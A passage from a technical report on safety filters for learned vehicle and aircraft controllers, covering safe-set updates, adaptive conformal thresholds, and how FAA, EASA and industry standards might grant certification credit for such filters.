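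The experiment is good evidence that checking the model helps, but it covers only one simple motion and one kind of surprise. A check's result also holds for only a short distance ahead. Suppose the braking error is 0.2 m/s² below its limit and can change by up to 0.01 m/s² per metre of road. At 20 m/s, the error is guaranteed to stay within the limit for only one more second, while a full stop takes at least four.

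### When an update leaves the vehicle outside the safe set

Even a correct update can invalidate the safety guarantee if it arrives when the vehicle is near the edge of the safe set. Suppose the filter assumes braking of at least 4.5 m/s², and the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle. It needs 44.4 m to stop, so it is just inside the safe set. New measurements then show that the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s². At that rate the vehicle needs 50 m to stop, which puts it 5 m outside the new safe set. Full braking is still the best response, but the proof no longer guarantees that the vehicle will stop in time.

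This cannot happen if updates only narrow the limits on the disturbance. Fisac and colleagues prove that the old safe set stays invariant if the new limits lie inside the old ones everywhere on that set's boundary. Even if an imperfect calculation leaves the present state out of the new set, the filter can keep using the old set until the vehicle enters the new one. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, likewise start with a conservative safe set and update it as the robot gathers data.

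Predictive filters can include a similar safeguard. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* also requires every plan to end in a terminal safe set. If an update narrows the range of disturbances in the model and the filter then fails to find a new plan, the vehicle can finish the old plan, which was safe for the wider range.

These methods do not help when the vehicle deteriorates. Worn brakes may fall below a limit that was correct last month, so the filter has to widen its limits again. It is safest to do this when the vehicle is stationary, because v is then zero and h equals d whatever the brakes can do. An aircraft could install such updates on the ground. If the brakes can lose at most 0.1 m/s² between stops, an allowance for that loss, about 1 m at 20 m/s, keeps the old limit usable until the next stop. Under this rule, the vehicle is certain to stay safe through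 every update if wear stays within the stated bound. Sudden damage breaks the bound, and no update rule can restore a safe set that the damage has already removed.

### Conformal adjustment

Some filters, such as those that estimate safety from camera images, have neither a verified safe set nor a reliable model. For these filters, conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set an error margin that should cover a chosen share of its future errors. The usual method assumes that the order of the data does not matter, which is false for a moving vehicle, so adaptive versions adjust the margin as new data arrive.

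Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this idea to a filter that learns both its safety value and its backup controller. Before each step, the filter predicts how safe the requested command is. After the step, it compares the prediction with a value calculated from the new observation. If past predictions were too optimistic, the filter demands a higher predicted value before it passes a request. It controls this allowance through a level that changes after each step by

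λ(α - error)

where error is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the allowance and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of errors, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower level means a larger allowance. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the level falls by 0.04 after an error and rises by 0.01 after a success, so it balances at one error in five.

The theorem bounds the long-run share of such errors by α. If the level starts at 0.2, the share after 1,000 steps is at most about 22%. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard one, and they do not certify that the backup controller is safe.

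They also state that at least a fraction 1 - α of the primary controller's steps will be safe by the learned measure. That does not follow from the theorem, which averages over all steps. If the backup controls 42% of the steps, as it did in one of their tests, all the permitted errors could fall in the other 58%. With α = 0.2, up to about a third of the primary controller's steps could then be unsafe.

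In the first experiment, a simulated car used overhead images to steer past two obstacles towards a goal. The filter was trained with constant speed and exact steering, and the tests added disturbances to both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A violation is a step on which the learned safety value fell below the threshold.

| Conditions | Violations, no filter | Violations, fixed threshold | Violations, adaptive threshold | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, adaptive |
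|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed disturbed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering disturbed | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The adaptive filter had fewer violations, but it also used the backup more, so a stricter fixed threshold might have done as well. The second experiment, with a more complex simulated car, gives better evidence because both filters used the backup for a little over 400 steps. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the fixed threshold allowed 140 violations per run and the adaptive one with α = 0.2 allowed only 36. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from nearly six per run without a filter to about one with either.

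These violations are determined by the learned safety value, not by collisions, so neither the theorem nor the table covers hazards that the network fails to recognise. The rule can also react slowly after a long run of accurate predictions. Once the level has risen to 1, it takes 25 consecutive errors to lower it enough that the filter must use the backup. At ten steps per second, that is 2.5 seconds, or 50 m at 20 m/s, although the growing allowance may trigger a switch sooner.

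An assurance argument can therefore use this filter only to support a probabilistic claim about how often its predictions are too optimistic. If up to 20% of predictions can be too optimistic, a filter running at ten steps per second could make 7,200 such errors an hour, which is too many to support a claim that accidents are rare. An applicant could still use the filter by treating it as part of the primary controller and placing a verified filter after it. The verified filter would support the invariance claim, and the learned filter could reduce how often the verified one has to act.

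## What regulators accept at present

Certification credit means that an authority accepts less evidence about one component because another component limits the harm the first can do. A safety filter is meant to replace the usual evidence about the network. Without credit, the filter still makes an aircraft safer, but the applicant has to supply that evidence and verify the filter as well.

The FAA and EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator, have been cautious about granting credit, and much of what they have published on learned systems has no legal force. Regulations bind every applicant and special conditions bind a single project, but proposals aren't binding until the authority adopts them, and guidance only describes what the authority expects. The US military decides what is acceptable under MIL-HDBK-516C, and the FAA and EASA documents don't settle that question.

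### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA published its roadmap in July 2024 and planned to keep revising it. The agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen controllers. These regulations require an applicant to show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures are mitigated to an acceptable level, but they don't prescribe how. The more detailed software guidance is inadequate because it relies on tracing the design to requirements. A filter argument for a frozen controller may therefore need only a method of compliance that the FAA accepts, not a new regulation.

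Online-learning controllers are further from acceptance. The FAA calls assurance methods for them "a lower priority" and in 2024 expected these methods to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. It thought methods agreed with other regulators might be possible in three to five years for highly critical frozen systems. It also suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

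Run-time assurance appears in the roadmap only as a research topic. The FAA describes it as monitoring a system's output and keeping it below a preset threshold, and says this may be extendable to learned AI. This is narrower than an invariance filter. A fixed limit on acceleration would not stop the braking vehicle from hitting the obstacle, because whether a command is safe depends on the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

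The FAA wants research to answer three questions about such systems:

- Did the designers build the evaluation model correctly?
- Why is the secondary system only a backup if it can guarantee safe performance?
- How confident should an authority be that it can?

The question about the backup has a good answer in an invariance argument. Full braking keeps the vehicle safe but never gets it to its destination, so something else has to drive. The question about the evaluation model concerns the argument's premises and has to be answered with evidence such as brake tests and sensor measurements. The question about confidence has no agreed answer, since users of methods for assessing assurance arguments set the threshold themselves.

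The FAA planned to finish one study of run-time assurance in late 2025. The study would evaluate a digital twin, a simulated counterpart of the real system, as a way to monitor AI in operation. The agency also scheduled position papers for early 2026 on specific uses of machine learning. Both dates have passed, so an applicant should ask for the current policy before relying on the 2024 roadmap.

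The filter argument is more promising under "Overarching Properties", a framework the FAA has worked on with NASA for assuring systems through assurance cases. The three properties are intent, correctness and innocuity, which mean roughly that the specified behaviour is the right one, the system does what is specified, and anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. An invariance proof addresses innocuity directly, but only for the hazards covered by its constraints. The framework is still under study.

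The FAA also says in the roadmap that it wants to gain experience with less critical systems first. Design assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would have no effect on safety. The FAA says that level D may be appropriate for a small uncrewed aircraft, even where a failure could lead to loss of control. Such an aircraft is therefore a more realistic first case for a filter argument than an airliner.

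### A neural network with an agreed method of compliance

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the FAA has agreed on how one neural network can comply with its rules. The network, from Collins Aerospace, recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. It is a level D function because it only gives advice. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results. Collins and the FAA then recorded the agreed method in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle new questions on a particular project.

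This is a useful precedent for certifying a network, but not for giving credit to a filter. The pilot's judgement keeps the consequences of a bad recommendation small, and the evidence is about the network itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network received no relief for being only one part of a larger piece of software. Cofer works for Collins, so the account is well informed but not independent.

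The FAA has also told industry which characteristics of a trained model it wants applicants to set requirements for. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

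None of this evidence addresses protection outside the model, so an applicant with a filter should expect to supply it in addition to the argument for the filter. Some of it would also support that argument. For example, the theorem behind the blended filter requires the network's command to be locally Lipschitz, and a sensitivity analysis could help to show that it is.

### EASA's proposals

The FAA is learning from individual projects, while EASA is writing a general framework first. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper sets out objectives for applicants and has separate parts on AI assurance and "AI safety risk mitigation", though EASA states that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The separation suggests that EASA would treat a filter as an addition to assurance of the network rather than a replacement for it.

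The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. In it, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. These specifications are generic, but AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) did not mention the second proposal when it listed its recent publications on AI in a conference paper for September 2026. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, includes the regulation on initial airworthiness among those to be amended. Until that regulation is amended, a manufacturer cannot tell exactly how the framework will affect the certification of a flight controller.

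EASA classifies AI systems mainly by the role of the human user. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems may take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A network that flies an aircraft is Level 2 if a pilot supervises it and Level 3 if nobody does. Adding a filter does not change the human's role, so a highly autonomous drone would fall outside the proposal however good its filter was.

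EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposed framework also limits criticality initially and prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on an unofficial drone-regulation blog, places these limits in clause DS.AI.010, which it says excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. An applicant should check the official wording to see whether "system" means the network alone or the network together with its filter.

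The way a controller was trained can also put it outside the proposal's scope. Aviación al Día describes that scope as data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning. Many learned flight controllers use reinforcement learning, which 120magl lists among the techniques that EASA will address later. Such a controller may be outside the present scope even if engineers freeze it before its first flight. An applicant could train a second network to copy the first one's commands, which would count as supervised learning. But the copy would also learn the original's mistakes, so this would not make the controller safer.

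EASA (2026) addressed reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which was published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. The issue also discusses Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA describes the document as exploratory, so it shows the direction of the agency's thinking but does not yet give applicants a route to approval.

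Approval by that route may take years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. Mitchell does not speak for EASA, and the agency already allows early applications through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025, but did not name the systems or their levels.

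These early applications also have to address explainability, meaning that engineers and users can understand how a system reaches its results. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* reports that EASA issued a special condition because the certification specifications for small aeroplanes lack adequate provisions on explainability and ethics. An invariance proof does not help with either, since it works without explaining anything about the network. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised the same objection more strongly, telling Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

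EASA's position leaves more room for a filter. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures where engineers cannot fully explain a model's internal logic, and that it is exploring run-time monitors and formal analysis of networks as possible means of compliance. A filter could therefore compensate for some of the missing explanation, but how much is still undecided.

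### The planned industry standard

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C as a means of compliance for airborne software. A joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is trying to produce an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues described it as a work in progress, with the first edition due in mid-2026. An applicant should check whether it has been published and whether the relevant authority has recognised it, because publication alone does not make a standard an accepted means of compliance.

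The planned first edition covers only levels C and D. The working group, which includes the authorities, could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B. The initial focus is on supervised learning before deployment. GlobalSpec's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) records an earlier decision not to consider online learning until the group had published the standard.

The standard adds a development process for the learned part of a system, covering its requirements, data, training and verification. Engineers then implement the trained model under the existing standards for software and hardware. They also have to show that the model performs on the aircraft's computer as it did in training, which they can do only after integrating it into the wider software or system.

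EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, and wanted it to reflect a wide range of industry practice. The FAA was concerned that the standard emphasised the development process over evaluation of the finished model. A filter argument fits the FAA's preference better, because it concerns how the finished system behaves and applies regardless of how engineers trained the network.

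### Learning and updating in service

EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Learning must happen offline, and each update must go through a controlled, documented change process. The FAA does not prohibit online learning in its roadmap, but it offers no method for approving it.

A filter makes a network irrelevant to safety only if it covers every hazard the network can cause. Without that coverage, an applicant cannot use the filter to argue that EASA's limit does not apply to the network. In the main military example, Rowanhill and colleagues judged the network's functions safety-critical even with a filter in place. An automatic gate on updates does not avoid the limit either, because a controller that changes in flight after passing tests is still learning in operation.

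Frozen controllers that are updated frequently are a better prospect. The FAA requires assurance for each new version, but it also says methods should make the effort of assuring a revision sufficient and proportional. A filter can help under the existing approach because much of the evidence about the filter and vehicle still applies after an update, so the applicant can concentrate on the rest.

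The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further and can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer specifies the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. It can then make those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

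FDA guidance allows such a plan to include updates that software makes automatically, so it can cover some forms of continuous learning. Every change has to fall within the approved description and pass the approved tests, which rules out a device that could change its behaviour in ways nobody had described. A device that adjusts one setting to each patient within stated limits might qualify.

A similar plan for the braking vehicle might allow engineers to retrain the network on new roads if they leave the filter unchanged and the new version passes fixed tests with a car following. The FAA's requirement to assure every version might still permit this if the agency accepted those tests as the assurance. But the FDA has no authority over aircraft, and a pacemaker or an image-analysis program raises different risks, so aviation regulators could use its practice as a model but are not bound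 by it.

### Whether a filter can reduce the assurance required

The table compares what the main documents offer an applicant with a filter.

| Document | Status | Learning in service | Less assurance for the network because of a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Research topic | Not offered; run-time assurance is a research topic |
| EASA concept papers | Guidance, with Issue 03 still a proposal | Issue 02 guidance assumes offline learning | No reduction merely for being part of a larger system |
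| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Excluded | May depend on how the limit on criticality counts the filter |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Industry standard, due in 2026 | Left until after the first edition | Depends on the system's safety assessment |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Industry standard | Included in its examples | Yes, if the surrounding components meet the required level |
| FDA change control plans | US law and guidance for medical devices | Specified changes only | Does not address aircraft filters |

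ASTM F3269-21 is the clearest support for credit, but an applicant can rely on it only if the authority accepts it for the project. Conventional civil practice also gives some support, because engineers can take a system's architecture into account under ARP4754A, the guideline the FAA names for setting assurance levels. If a catastrophe would require errors in two independent items, they can assign level A to one and a level as low as C to the other.

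On this basis, a network behind a level A filter might need only level C, which would bring it within the planned scope of ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the safety assessment process stays largely unchanged under the new standard, which supports this reading.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, report that EASA will at first accept only applications in which the learned part contains no level A or B items. They also report that the part's level cannot be reduced simply because it belongs to a larger system, and that the part must meet "the full rigor of its assigned level". On a narrow reading, engineers can still count the filter when they assign the level, but the network must then meet that level in full. On a broad reading, the network takes the level of the whole function, so a filter does not lower it and a network in a catastrophic function is excluded. The words "assigned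 level" favour the narrow reading, but the paper's warning against assuming a lower criticality within a higher-level system favours the broad one. An applicant should settle this with EASA before designing the aircraft around a filter.

Even on the narrow reading, the filter has to be independent of the network. If both use the same camera estimate, one error could affect both and cause an accident. The filter would need a separate source of position data, or an estimate that itself meets level A.

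The filter must also cover the hazards for which the applicant claims credit. Suppose the network could fly an aircraft into the ground, which would be catastrophic, or turn hard enough to damage the wing, classed here one step lower, at level B. If the filter prevents only ground collisions, the wing hazard keeps the network at level B, outside the planned scope of ED-324. If the filter also limits load and the remaining hazards are no worse than level C, the standard can apply.

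The condition on reliability is hard to meet because it requires evidence about the network that the filter was supposed to make unnecessary. The ARP4754A reduction assumes that an accident requires errors in two items, but if the network often issues unsafe commands, the filter is the only real protection. To claim credit for two layers, the applicant has to show that the network seldom issues such commands. Otherwise, the applicant has to justify the filter as sufficient by itself.

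EASA has accepted similar reasoning for AI tools that approved organisations use on the ground. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A safety filter checks every command independently, but only against the filter's constraints, so the verification is not full in EASA's sense. A ground tool's output can also wait until someone has checked it, whereas a filter in flight has a fraction of a second to find a safe replacement command.
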